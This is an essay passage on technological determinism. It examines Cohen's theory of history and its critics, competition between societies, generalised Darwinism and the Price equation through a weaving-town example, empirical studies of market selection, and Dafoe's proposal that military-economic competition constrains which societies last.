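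Naturalists before Darwin are a closer comparison. They could see that animals' parts suit the way they live too well to be chance, and they were right that usefulness had something to do with it, but many of them thought a designer was responsible. They also had thousands of species to compare, and the child may have seen hundreds of matches, whereas Cohen had only a handful of economic structures. Elster observed that the rise of capitalism seems to be the only instance of the law that is supposed to explain it.

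With so few cases, a common cause of the kind Veyne described is very hard to rule out. A plague, for example, might make labour so scarce that serfs could bargain their way out of serfdom, and the same scarcity might make wage labour and better tools the most productive way to farm. Productive relations would then appear just when they would raise output, but not because they would raise it. Cohen's reply shows that his theory could be true even though nobody knows the mechanism, but it provides little evidence that the theory is true.

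When critics pressed him, Cohen did suggest a mechanism. *What Is Living and What Is Dead in the Marxist Theory of History* (Chibber, 2011) reports it as the claim that people favour economic structures that let them meet their needs with less work. Chibber finds it implausible that people could choose on this basis, because they rarely get to choose among economic structures at all. Whichever structure they have also gives some group power, and that group will defend it even when a more productive alternative appears.

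Chibber also argues that Cohen needs more than a preference for productive structures. Several structures might allow production to grow, so to explain why a society ended up with a particular one, Cohen has to claim that it was the best available for growth. Chibber calls this the optimality thesis. It requires a mechanism that selects the best structure over the second best, which is much more demanding than one that only eliminates disastrous structures.

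### Does productive power tend to grow?

The development thesis is also open to doubt. As Spectre's *Dilemmas of Analytical Marxism* notes, Cohen based it on human rationality. He argued that people have always had too little of what they need, but are intelligent enough to find better ways of producing it and rational enough to use them. Productive power should therefore grow over time.

In a review published in 1982, the political philosopher Joshua Cohen rejected this argument. His counterexamples included the "long period" of Chinese history, in which production did not advance as the thesis implies it should, and the "second serfdom" in Poland, where landlords tied peasants to their estates again. The people involved could have been acting rationally. A Polish landlord could increase his income by demanding more days of unpaid work, and a peasant who expected to lose any gain had no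 reason to risk planting a new crop.

The historian Robert Brenner developed this point in his essay in Roemer's collection. Peasants who have their own land can feed themselves first and sell only what is left, so a more efficient neighbour does not threaten them. Lords can raise their income by force. Neither group is under systematic pressure to cut costs. That pressure begins only when producers have to buy what they need, because they must then sell their goods at a competitive price. Brenner concluded that modern economic growth required capitalist property relations to exist first, whereas Cohen explained those relations by the growth they would produce. Brenner's view fits Heilbroner's claim that technology came to seem like an independent force only in a particular period.

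Wright and two philosophers, Andrew Levine and Elliott Sober, tried to save a weaker version of the theory in *Reconstructing Marxism*. They dropped the optimality thesis and required only that an economic structure be compatible with the further development of the productive forces. They also replaced the steady tendency to grow with the claim that productive power is "sticky downward", meaning that it may stand still for long periods but seldom falls. They reasoned that hardly anyone gains from a lasting fall in productivity, while someone usually gains from a rise.

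Even such a weak tendency can make progress almost certain over a long period. Suppose that a society has a 0.1 chance of advancing in any century and never falls back. The chance of no advance in *n* centuries is then 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 0.81 after two centuries, 0.66 after four, 0.35 after ten and only about 0.015 after forty. A historian who looked at any one of those forty centuries would probably see no progress.

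The result depends heavily on the assumption that productive power never falls. If each century instead brings a 0.1 chance of one step up and a 0.05 chance of one step down, standing still and advancing are both still more likely than falling back, as Wright, Levine and Sober require. But after forty centuries, the chance that the society is no further ahead than when it started is about 0.27. The calculation also assumes that each century is independent of the last, although a ruling class that blocks improvements in one century may still be there to block them in the next. If half of all societies had rulers who could do this indefinitely, the chance of no advance would never drop below a half.

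Chibber thinks such rulers are a serious problem for the theory. A new tool may save a peasant some work, but the lord may take the extra output. The tool may also make peasants more independent or harder to supervise, so lords sometimes have good reason to keep it out. Chibber accepts that societies seldom give up productive techniques they already have, but sees no general pressure to improve them. On this reading, the productive forces rule out economic structures that would cause a large fall in output, and class struggle determines which of the many remaining structures a society gets.

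This is a form of soft determinism. In the example of the weaving town, it would rule out the whole country returning to spinning and weaving by hand, at least while people still expected to buy cheap cloth. It would not determine whether shareholders, the weavers or a ministry owned the mills.

In *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, Joshua Cohen raised a related objection to G. A. Cohen's later revisions. G. A. Cohen had come to hold that an economic structure "fetters" the productive forces when another structure would do better, and he suggested judging this by the standard of living. Joshua Cohen asked what would count as a higher standard, since a change might bring more pay for more work, or raise the average while making the poorest worse off. Unless the theory specifies how to compare such outcomes, it is unclear which changes it predicts.

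G. A. Cohen had also limited the theory, so that it explained religion, politics and ideas only where they affected material development. Joshua Cohen replied that this could leave out much of what people care about most. The end of a form of slavery, or an extension of political rights, might make no difference to productivity, in which case the limited theory would not explain it.

### Competition between societies

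The rescue attempts described so far looked for a mechanism inside each society. The philosopher Christopher Bertram noted in *International Competition in Historical Materialism* (1990) that classical Marxist accounts had also treated the change from one social form to another as internal to each society, even though Marxists knew that techniques and institutions spread between societies. Bertram and the social theorist Alan Carling proposed that competition between societies could supply the missing feedback loop.

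On this account, a society whose economic structure holds back production has fewer resources for trade and war. More productive rivals may conquer it, dominate its markets or frighten its rulers into reform. More productive structures therefore replace less productive ones, even if nobody chooses a structure because of its effect on output. This meets Elster's demand for a mechanism, since a structure's effect on production helps to determine whether it lasts. But it also makes the theory depend on competition between societies, since an isolated society could keep an unproductive structure indefinitely.

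In *Analytical Marxism and Historical Materialism*, Carling compared the theory with Darwin's. Class struggle produces new economic structures, as genetic change produces new variants, and selection then determines what happens to them. Carling took his main example from Brenner's account of Europe after the Black Death. French lords failed to take control of the land from their peasants. Lords east of the Elbe forced peasants into a new serfdom. English lords could not restore serfdom but kept control of the land, which led to capitalist farming.

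Chibber explains how Carling turned this history into a general argument. Europe was politically divided, so different kinds of feudalism could exist side by side. Its population repeatedly grew and collapsed, and each collapse reopened the struggle between lords and peasants. As long as some regions were like England, one of them would eventually become capitalist, though the century could vary. Competition would then spread capitalism.

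Chibber's most basic objection is that war selects for military strength, and productive efficiency is only one source of it. An empire of ten million people who each yield one unit of surplus can outspend a state of two million who each yield three. Carling admitted that a large, backward empire could defeat a smaller, more advanced rival. *Survival of the Weakest*, a formal model of conflict between societies, even assumes that an extractive society is more likely than an inclusive one to win a direct contest.

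Winning a war also does not by itself spread an economic structure. The winners would have to rebuild the conquered country's property relations, which takes far more administrative power than defeating its army. They may not want to if they can collect tribute from the existing lords.

Alternatively, rulers might copy more productive rivals without being conquered. Chibber doubts that they would, because their power comes from the old economic structure and reforms often have unintended results. This is convincing when the threat from abroad is mild, but less so when rulers expect to be conquered, since they will then lose their power if they do nothing and may keep some of it if they reform. Historical evidence is needed to establish how often states have faced such a choice.

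Chibber's last objection is that Carling generalised from an exceptional case. Capitalist economies were so much more productive than earlier ones that they could be expected to win eventually, even if military strength depends on many other things. The differences between earlier economic structures were much smaller, so luck, tactics and size could easily outweigh them. Carling eventually suggested that competition might give history only a bias, "weaker than a tendency but considerably stronger than nothing at all". This is a much weaker claim than Cohen's theory of all human history, but the difference matters less for explaining the power loom, which spread when the productivity gap was unusually large.

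## When selection explains social change

Elster accepted that the habit of oiling looms every morning could spread because mills without it went bankrupt, even if no owner knew that the habit was profitable. Carling's account of competing societies also relies on selection, in which a population changes because some variants survive or grow more than others. Selection could spread a technology without anyone deciding to spread it, so it is an obvious candidate for explaining technological autonomy. But it works only under certain conditions, and imitation can produce much the same pattern.

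### What selection requires

Generalised Darwinism is the view that Darwin's principles apply to firms, customs and institutions as well as to species. The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen (2006), in *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*, defend it by describing a kind of population that exists in both nature and society. Its members differ from each other, face local scarcity, and can keep or pass on solutions to their problems. An explanation of how such a population changes has to cover:

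- Variation: how the members come to differ, and what replenishes the differences.
- Inheritance: how useful solutions last or pass from one member to another.
- Selection: why some members last longer, or leave more copies, than others.

In the weaving town, some mills have power looms and others have hand looms, most mills keep the same looms from one year to the next, and the mills with power looms grow faster. Together, these three conditions cause power looms to produce a rising share of the cloth, and the rise stops if any of them fails. If every mill already has power looms, there is nothing to select. If owners swap their equipment at random each January, a mill that grew because of its looms may no longer have them. If the town council covers every mill's losses, the hand-loom mills survive too.

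Hodgson and Knudsen stress that the outcomes of selection need not be moral, just or even efficient, except relative to a particular environment. For example, a mill that poisons the river may outlast one that does not.

Their definition of selection is very broad. It counts a change in frequencies between an earlier set of entities and a later one as selection if the change depended on the entities' properties, so it includes cases where people imitate one custom more than another. That breadth suits a general theory, but it obscures a distinction that matters for technological autonomy. Power looms could have spread because hand-loom mills closed, in which case the owners who disliked power looms may never have changed their minds. But if the looms spread because those owners bought them, an explanation has to include the owners' reasons.

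### Three objections

People usually try something because they expect it to work, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful. Nelson (2005) points out in *Evolutionary Social Science and Universal Darwinism* that engineers consider many designs, and test some in simulations and wind tunnels, before they release one. Much of the selection therefore happens before any design reaches the market. Hodgson and Knudsen reply that intentions have causes too, and that people cannot know whether something truly new will succeed.

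Both points seem right, but selection still explains less when people have foresight. If every owner could tell which loom would be profitable, they would all buy it and no mill would have to fail. Nelson adds that engineers can learn a lot about a machine before anyone uses it, while managers can rarely test a new way of organising a business without adopting it. Selection should therefore matter more for habits like oiling, whose benefits are hard to see, than for power looms, whose output anyone can count.

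Another objection is that nothing in society clearly replicates. Biologists distinguish replicators, such as genes, from interactors, such as the organisms that carry them. The philosophers Reydon and Scholz argued that organisational ecology, which studies how populations of organisations change, could not identify either "of the right sort" in business. Dollimore (2014) replied that empirical studies of business populations answer this problem, and Hodgson and Knudsen treat habits, rules and routines as the things that people copy. The objection has little force for machines. A mill that owns power looms this year will probably own them next year, so if the mill grows, power looms produce a larger share of output even if nobody copies anything. The objection is more serious for traits such as a firm's attitude to risk, which may change with every new manager.

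The most damaging criticism is that the scheme is too abstract to explain anything. Levit, Hossfeld and Witt (2011) argue in *Can Darwinism be “Generalized” and of what use would this be?* that explaining an actual process requires specific hypotheses, and that the general principles neither imply these hypotheses nor make them easier to find. Hodgson and Knudsen concede that the principles, though necessary, are never sufficient, since natural selection alone cannot explain why some birds are dull and others colourful.

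In *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg (2017) assumes for the sake of argument that every social practice of interest is a Darwinian adaptation, and still finds that this rarely helps explain them. A biologist studying an animal can start with a short list of pressures, such as finding food, avoiding predators and attracting mates. A social practice, by contrast, may spread through conquest, high birth rates, profit, prestige or conformity, and historians have usually considered these already. Even if we learn that a practice spread because prestigious people had it, we still have to ask why they were prestigious and why others copied them.

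Generalised Darwinism is still useful as a checklist after Bagg's criticism. Anyone who claims that selection spread a technology should be able to identify what varied, what persisted and what made some members grow. Bagg also draws the practical lesson that persuading particular people to give up a harmful practice will not end it while conditions still favour those who keep it, so someone has to change the conditions.

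### From surviving firms to evolving routines

Economists came to selection through a dispute about their standard assumption that firms maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that maximising profit gives a firm no guidance under uncertainty. Each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the action with the higher average return may also carry the risk of a larger loss. He proposed looking instead at what happens afterwards in the market, where firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear.

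He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the travellers will be after a few hours without knowing anything about how they think. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of travel changes, although no traveller has changed course. The critics of technology needed this kind of process, because it gives a population a direction that none of its members chose.

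Alchian claimed less for selection than some later economists did. To survive, firms need only make positive profits and do better than their actual competitors, as in a race where all the runners loaf. Luck can also look like skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and each pair tosses a coin once a second, eight hours a day, until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A mill's survival for a century is therefore weak evidence that its methods are good unless one knows how many mills started. After showing what chance alone could do, Alchian added imitation and trial and error to his account.

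Milton Friedman (1953) used competition to defend the standard theory. He thought that asking business people how they make decisions was about as useful as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. According to Nelson, Friedman and Fritz Machlup held that the theory concerned the results of firms' actions, not their reasoning, and that competition ensured that the surviving firms maximised profit.

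Critics, including Sidney Winter in 1964, answered that a theory based on competitive selection should be openly evolutionary, and that its supporters should prove the result in a model instead of asserting it. The weaving town shows why the proof might fail, since the best method may not take over even when competition is fierce. Perhaps a mill could make cloth for 6 pence a yard, but nobody has built one, so the mills that make it for 7 pence win. An owner might find the cheapest method by chance one year and drop it the next, so that the profits go to a mill that no longer uses it. Or the owner of the most profitable mill might spend the money on a country house instead of expanding.

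Nelson and Winter built models of this kind and collected the work in a 1982 book. The firms in their models follow routines rather than calculating the best action. They look for better routines when results are poor, and expand when they are profitable. Selection and learning therefore operate together, and neither guarantees that firms end up with the best routine available.

Testing such a theory requires a measure of fitness other than success. *Levels of structural change (2020)*, which studies Chinese firms from 1998 to 2014, treats a firm's fitness as its evolutionary success, measured by growth, but notes that theoretical models can equate fitness with capabilities, market share or productivity. If fitness only meant growth, the claim that fitter firms grow more could not be false. To test whether selection favours cheap production, a researcher has to measure costs first and then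 see whether they predict growth.

### Separating selection from imitation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, divides the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in the members themselves. Biologists developed it, but *The generalized Price equation* (2020) notes that economists have used it to model the evolution of firms.

Let *q* be a mill's share of the town's cloth, and let *z* be 1 if the mill uses power looms and 0 if it uses hand looms. Multiplying *q* by *z* for each mill and adding up the results gives *Z*, the share of cloth that comes from power looms. *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters* (2013) derives the equation from the ordinary rule for a change in a product. *Z* can change because the mills' shares change while their looms stay the same, or because the looms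 change:

Δ*Z* = sum of (Δ*q* × *z*) + sum of (new *q* × Δ*z*)

Now let *w* be a mill's growth factor, meaning next year's output divided by this year's, and let *W* be the average of *w* across the town, weighted by output. A mill's new share is its old share times *w*/*W*, so the equation becomes:

Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*W*

The selection term is the covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), which is positive when mills with power looms grow faster than the rest. The transmission term, where E is an average weighted by current output, measures the effect of mills switching looms.

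Suppose 20% of the cloth comes from mills with power looms, which grow by 10% a year, while the other mills don't grow and no mill switches looms. The average growth factor is 1.02. With two kinds of mill, the covariance is the product of their shares and the difference in their growth rates, or 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. Dividing by 1.02 gives a rise of about 1.6 percentage points, so after a year power looms produce 21.6% of the cloth.

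At the start, power looms produce one yard of cloth for every four yards woven by hand. If that ratio grows by 10% a year, power looms reach half the market when 1.1 to the power *t* equals 4, which takes about 15 years. If it grows by only 2% a year, they take about 70 years. The original owners would probably be dead by then, and the town might have stopped making cloth.

Imitation, in which members of a population copy a variant that seems to succeed, changes these figures greatly. Suppose that each year, mills making 5% of the remaining hand-woven cloth install power looms and start to grow faster the year after. In the first year, selection still adds 1.6 points to the share of power looms, but the transmission term adds 3.9.

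| Extra growth of power-loom mills | Years to reach half, selection alone | Years to reach half, with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 15 | 6 |
| 2% a year | 70 | 8 |
| None | Never | 9 |

With imitation, the size of the growth advantage has little effect on how fast power looms spread. They would take over even if they gave no advantage, as long as owners believed they did. That can't happen through selection alone, because selection requires the looms, or something that goes with them, to make mills grow.

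The adoption curve may not show which process is at work. Suppose all mills stay the same size, and the proportion of hand-loom owners who switch each year is a tenth of the power looms' current share. In the first year 2% of them switch, and the share of power looms rises from 20% to 21.6%, just as it did under selection. It also takes about as long to reach half. A historian would need records of individual mills to tell the two processes apart.

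The equation also does not identify causes. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* points out that it is a mathematical identity and cannot by itself predict what will happen. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) prefers it for organisations because it rests on covariances and presumes no cause. If mills beside the canal grow faster because transport is cheap, and can also bring in heavy looms more easily, the selection term will be positive even though the looms did not cause the growth.

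The transmission term can also be misleading. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022) applies the equation to the rules of online communities and calls everything outside the selection term "stochastic forces". In the weaving town, that label would cover the deliberate choices of owners who visited a rival's mill, did the calculations and ordered the same looms.

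The economist Ulrich Witt argues that the diffusion of new ideas drives cultural change more than selection does. Aldrich, Hodgson, Hull and colleagues (2008), in *In defence of generalized Darwinism*, reply that this only makes the transmission term larger than the selection term, which is an empirical question and doesn't threaten Darwinian principles. That is a fair defence of the principles, but if Witt is right, most of the explanation lies in why people copy the ideas they do.

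Competition can cause the copying. The reluctant owner bought power looms after the price of cloth fell to 8 pence, and that purchase counts toward the transmission term because the mill survived and changed. A small selection term therefore does not show that competitive pressure is weak. If every owner buys the looms before going bankrupt, the selection term could be close to zero even if the pressure is overwhelming.

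### How strong is market selection?

Economists have measured something similar by dividing an industry's productivity growth among its sources. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025), a study of Indonesian firms, sets out a widely used method by Marc Melitz and Sašo Polanec. Surviving firms contribute by becoming more productive and by losing market share to the more productive survivors. Entrants add to growth if they are more productive than the survivors, and exits add to it if the firms that close are less productive. If the mills that close had a tenth of the market and were 20% less productive than the survivors, their exit raises average productivity by about 2%.

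The results vary widely. In a 2001 study, the economists Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan broke down productivity growth in American manufacturing plants between 1977 and 1987. Improvement within continuing plants accounted for 48% of the growth, the replacement of closing plants by new ones for 26%, and plants that gained both productivity and market share for 34%. The movement of market share towards plants that were already more productive, the closest thing to pure selection among survivors, contributed minus 8%.

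Selection looks stronger in some other cases. Richard Disney, Jonathan Haskel and Ylva Heden studied British manufacturing from 1980 to 1992. They attributed about half of the growth in labour productivity to entry, exit and shifts in market share. For total factor productivity, which also takes account of capital and materials, the figure was 80 to 90%. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that nearly all productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from new shops replacing less productive ones. But much of this took place inside chains that opened and closed their own branches, and a branch closed by its head office has not failed in the way that Alchian's firms did.

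Part of the variation comes from the method. Over a longer period, more of the original firms have closed, so entry and exit account for more of the growth. The benchmark chosen for new firms also matters. With a different method, Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow examined private nonfarm businesses in the United States from 1983 to 2013 and inferred that most growth came from existing firms, mainly as they improved their own products. The strength of selection can also change. Ryan Decker and colleagues reported in 2020 that American businesses' hiring had become less responsive to their productivity since the 1980s, so more productive businesses were outgrowing others by less.

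Together, these studies suggest that market selection affects productivity but seldom acts alone, and that in many industries change within firms matters more than the replacement of some firms by others. The studies do not measure how much firms changed because they feared rivals. They also provide only indirect evidence about the power loom, because they measure productivity rather than the spread of particular machines.

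Newer evidence on products also suggests that markets can be slow to remove weaker variants. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For 29 capabilities, such as memory speed, they compared each component with the best level reached by its year. For the median capability, only 1.46% of records reached at least 75% of that level. The catalogues do not record sales, so the best components may have a larger share of sales than of listings. Still, selection for performance is weak when customers do not need more of it. A buyer who needs a cheap part for an old design, for example, has little reason to pay for the fastest one. M'Hamdi and Jeong suggest that the value of an improvement in a given use, and the cost of switching, may explain why so many weaker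 products remain.

### When there are only a few competitors

In a small population, chance can easily outweigh an advantage. Suppose that organisations with a certain practice have a 60% chance of surviving a decade and those without it have a 50% chance. If there are 1,000 of each, the group with the practice will almost certainly have more survivors. If there are three of each, that group will have more survivors only 44% of the time, and fewer 25% of the time.

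Small populations also make it hard to tell what selection favoured. If one of five rival states collapses, its army, religion, tax system and railways may all disappear together, and four survivors are too few to show which of these features mattered. Small populations may also lack variation, because a few competitors who watch each other closely may all end up doing the same thing. Hodgson and Knudsen note that imitation and conformity tend to reduce variety within a society, and that outside shocks sometimes break the resulting rigidity, as when American warships arrived in Tokyo Bay before the Meiji Restoration.

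States also fail the condition of retention. A state can replace its army's weapons, its tax system and its government many times before it ceases to exist, if it ever does. Technologies and institutions may therefore spread among states mostly because rulers copy them or impose them on others. Selection among a society's own techniques needs no rival societies. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, simulate a single society that adopts some changes at random and others only if they make its technology fit its needs better. In a real society, people have to judge that fit, so an account of this process has to include what they wanted and who had the power to decide.

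The leading AI firms are an even smaller population than states. They can change their methods within months, learn from each other's products and hire each other's staff, while investors can keep a firm going through years of losses. The firms will therefore probably change their practices much faster than bankruptcy can select among them. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has made a separate argument that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves, which could form a far larger population than the firms that build them.

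Even so, a single rival is enough to put competitive pressure on a firm or a state. If the town had two mills and one cut its price to 8 pence, the other's owner would still have to respond. But two mills are too few for selection to explain much, so an explanation of the response would depend on what that owner knew, feared and could afford.

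## Dafoe's proposal that competition limits which societies can last

The political scientist Allan Dafoe made the most explicit attempt to give technological determinism a mechanism, in a 2015 paper that grew out of his doctoral thesis. His proposal, which he called military-economic adaptationism, is that economic and military competition limits which combinations of technology and society can last. Dafoe used this idea to explain why technology so often seems to follow a course that nobody chose, whereas Carling had used competition between societies to rescue Marx's theory of history.

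Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for social constructivism, which explains technologies by the ideas, interests and decisions of the people involved. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he recalled that the department regarded determinism as a straw man that nobody serious believed. He argued in the paper that critics had used the word "determinism" to dismiss claims that deserved an answer.

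### What Dafoe means by technology and determinism

Bimber wanted to reserve "technology" for physical artefacts, but Dafoe accepts its use for any machine, technique, institution or whole system that serves a function. He reasons mostly about sociotechnical systems, which he also calls "ways of living". One such system includes the power loom, the factory, the wage contract, the coal supply and the bank that lends to the mill.

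If wage contracts are part of the technology, it makes little sense to say that the technology caused them. Dafoe's broad definition therefore prevents him from defending the claim that machines alone produce a certain kind of society. But it suits his claim that competition limits which societies can last, because a country that faces a rival's looms also faces the tax revenue, ships and disciplined workforce that come with them.

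Dafoe treats determinism as a family of claims that stress technology's autonomy or its power to shape society. One is technological politics, in which people build their goals into things, as when the planners of Paris laid out straight boulevards that made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Another is technological momentum, the inertia of a system that people have already paid for, such as American cities spread out around the car. He also includes Winner's drift of unintended consequences, as well as long trends, such as faster transport and greater energy use, that continue for centuries under very different rulers.

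The boulevards are hardly evidence of autonomy, since someone intended their effect and achieved it. Dafoe's mechanism is mainly meant to account for long-term trends, some of which are hard to explain by what people wanted. Farming, for example, spread even though it probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years.

### Choice close up, constraint at a distance

The historian Thomas Misa made an earlier version of Dafoe's argument about scale in 1988, when he reviewed ten years of writing on technology and found no agreement about determinism. Philosophers were its keenest supporters. Some business historians held that technology had determined the structure of the modern company, while labour historians described workers who weakened, changed or defeated their managers' plans for new machines. But Misa thought that the scale of a study mattered more than its discipline.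 Writers who took a broad view gave machines a causal role in history, but he argued that no such role was possible in close-up studies.

This pattern could mean that a large-scale view hides people's choices and makes the machine look like the cause, or that the constraint is real but takes a long time to show. Misa (2009), in *Findings follow framings*, treated the conflict as a problem of method and recommended research that moves between small, medium and large scales. Dafoe makes the stronger claim that each kind of finding can be true at its own scale. For example, the minutes of a town meeting might record arguments about power looms and a vote to ban them, while a table of cloth production over the next century might show no trace of the ban.

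Dafoe compares the dispute to one among imaginary scientists who study waves. Some have found that wind ruffles the water, and others that thrown rocks make waves. Another scientist reports that water all over the world is highest when the Moon is overhead, but can't explain why. The others would be wrong to dismiss this finding just because nobody knows the mechanism.

The tide analogy has the same weakness as Cohen's child with the match, because tides come in every day while world history has happened only once. Dafoe grants that the lack of a mechanism challenges determinism, and he tries to meet that challenge.

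### The open door

Many historians of technology instead prefer the view, introduced by the medievalist Lynn White Jr. in 1962, that a new technology opens a door without making anyone go through it. White argued that the stirrup let an armoured horseman put his weight behind a lance, and that this helped bring about feudalism in eighth-century Europe. Critics accused him of determinism, but he had called the stirrup a catalyst that had this effect only because of what was already in Frankish society.

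The military historian Alex Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, adopted the metaphor and added that people also open the door. People therefore make choices both in inventing a technology and in adopting it, and technology is "a possibility, not an imperative". Roland (2020), in *Is military technology deterministic?*, later reached the broader conclusion that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic.

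Dafoe agrees that technology only opens the door, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Suppose two neighbouring countries can both have power looms, and one bans them because its people value hand weaving. The looms themselves don't prevent the ban, but it makes cloth more expensive, so the country exports less, collects less tax and can pay for fewer ships. Its neighbour takes over its export markets and perhaps demands a port. Eventually the first country drops the ban, copies more of its neighbour's arrangements, or loses a war and has those arrangements imposed on it.

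How long this takes depends on how fast the gap grows and how well protected the country is. Suppose the countries start with equal output, which then grows by 2% a year with looms and 1% without. After ten years, the gap is only about 10%. If an invader needs one and a half times its victim's output, the country with the ban is safe for about 40 years. If the sea raises the requirement to three times, the country is safe for about 110 years, by which time everyone who voted for the ban will have died. Close-up studies can therefore find that societies have real choices, even if those choices make little difference in the long run.

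If the ban lowers the country's output by a tenth but does not slow its growth, its neighbour's advantage stays at about 1.1 to 1 and the ban can last indefinitely. Competition removes arrangements whose costs compound, or that were already close to the limit, but a society can keep many preferences that reduce its output.

Roland and Dafoe therefore disagree less than their language suggests. Roland writes that people can always resist historical forces, and Dafoe can accept this because his claim is about what happens to people after they resist. Roland also concedes that those who develop weapons and those who want them can form a self-sustaining system that leads its members where they would not have chosen to go. He attributes this to political and economic forces rather than to technology, but Dafoe's mechanism is itself made up of such forces.

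Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses Roland's metaphor against recent scenarios of AI risk and objects that determinist accounts underplay institutions and collective action. Jedlička faults two of these scenarios for leaving out negative feedback, meaning reactions that slow a change down, such as weavers smashing looms. On Dafoe's account, such reactions occur but fail if they leave a country too weak relative to its rivals. They could succeed if weavers in the rival countries smashed looms too.

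### Conquest, copying and foresight

The process Dafoe describes as selection also includes imitation and forced change. If the country with looms outgrows the other, that is selection. If the other country sends officials abroad to study factories and then builds its own, that is imitation. If a conqueror abolishes the ban by decree, the society still exists but has been forced to change, which is neither selection nor voluntary imitation.

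Governments may also act before they have lost anything. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection, an idea he takes from a historian of aviation. Just as engineers can use a wind tunnel to reject bad wings before flight, war ministry officials can imagine a defeat and buy rifles to prevent it.

States are few and seldom disappear, so the mechanism probably works mostly through copying and foresight. This makes it hard to test. Dafoe acknowledges that once people have internalised a threat, a historian could equally say that they were driven by an ideology, such as a belief in capitalism or military greatness. People can also feel the threat when it is weak or absent. *Questioning Technological Determinism through Empirical Research* reports that the idea technology leaders weighed most heavily in their decisions was that one must keep up with technology or be left behind. Walton (2019) observes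 in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative in war.

Belief in competition can therefore produce the behaviour that Dafoe attributes to competition. Dotson (2015) cites Dafoe's paper among works on how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable, and notes the antidemocratic slant of determinism. Constructivists similarly object that talk of inevitability discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe replies that reformers with a naive view of what is possible will waste their effort where the system pushes back. Which worry is more serious depends on the case, and the best evidence is what happened to those who did not keep up. If they lost little, belief in competition was the main cause of the behaviour.

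### How much the mechanism explains

Dafoe's mechanism is best at explaining why people adopt technologies they would rather not adopt. *Technological inevitability* (2008) describes a simpler logic behind determinism, in which people notice the opportunities a technology creates and invest to exploit them. That logic accounts for an eager mill owner, but it takes fear of a stronger neighbour to explain why a government that would have preferred to keep looms out lets them in.

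The price of cloth could not fully explain why courts and schools adjust. Dafoe's mechanism helps to explain it, because the states that run them also compete with each other. A government that fears its neighbour has a reason to teach engineering, reform its taxes and rewrite its property law, even if no mill owner asks it to. This rivalry between states is Dafoe's main addition to Heilbroner's account, which set war aside.

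Rivalry can explain why a technology persists despite resistance as long as rivals still use it and it still adds to their strength. A ban would harm the weavers' country in any generation, and would harm it more as the gap with its rivals grew. But much of what people find hard to get rid of, such as a suburb built around cars, may have little to do with national strength, so something else must keep it in place.

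The mechanism explains broad trends in technical change better than it explains particular designs. Competition selects for whatever adds to wealth and power, so over centuries we would expect faster ships and more energy per person. Governments that want an advantage also pay inventors to look for it. Roland compares them to people who are anxious to go through a door and may hire others to open it. Neither competition nor this funding determines which loom engineers will build. Dafoe suspects that one technical path was often much more viable than the others from the start. If so, the advantages and disadvantages of the designs explain the direction of technical change, and competition only harms those who stay on a worse path.

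### Is there only one competitive way to live?

Dafoe claims that competition constrains societies to deterministic paths. That would be true only if very few arrangements were competitive, but rivals can meet the same pressure in different ways. Roland notes that between the world wars Britain and the United States, separated by sea from continental Europe, developed strategic bombers, while the main continental powers concentrated on fighters. Dafoe could answer that geography made different aircraft useful to different countries, and that all of them built air forces. This is a good answer, but it implies that competition determined much less than the whole outcome. Competition would determine even less about religion, family life or the ownership of the aircraft factories, unless these affected military strength.

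Dafoe's paper allows for this by treating military-economic adaptationism as a special case of a wider theory, sociotechnical selectionism, that also allows constructivist explanations. In the interview, he describes layers of selection. Local choices and culture operate within limits set by economic and military competition, which is itself limited by the environment, since a society can win all its wars and still exhaust its soil. The layers sensibly combine the two schools, but a theory that accommodates both free choice and constraint predicts little until someone specifies how tight each limit is, much as generalised Darwinism needed specific hypotheses.

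Another danger is calling an arrangement competitive just because it won. According to Roland, states from Egypt to Mesopotamia adopted chariots from the eighteenth century BCE or ceased to compete in war. The Egyptians and Hittites committed an estimated 5,000 chariots to the battle of Kadesh in 1275 BCE, but within a century chariots had lost their dominance. Roland mentions iron weapons, new infantry tactics and the ruinous cost of the arms race as possible reasons, and treats the collapse as evidence against determinism. A defender of Dafoe can say that competition first favoured chariots and later favoured something else, but the defender could have explained any outcome this way.

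As with the fitness of firms, the remedy is to measure strength first, for instance by tax revenue or the range of a navy's guns, and then check whether weaker societies changed or fell. The theory also needs a time limit, because if a society can lag behind for 250 years and still count as a case of competition eventually taking effect, no length of survival could refute the theory. This question of timing arises in Dafoe's main historical case, Tokugawa Japan, which largely gave up firearms until American steamships arrived in 1853.

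Another objection is that people also created competition. Markets depend on property law, and a government that can create markets can also protect a mill from them. Wars depend on states, whose relations change. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours and does not design its cities around the fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition had declined a lot, though he thought appeals to national security still influenced domestic politics.

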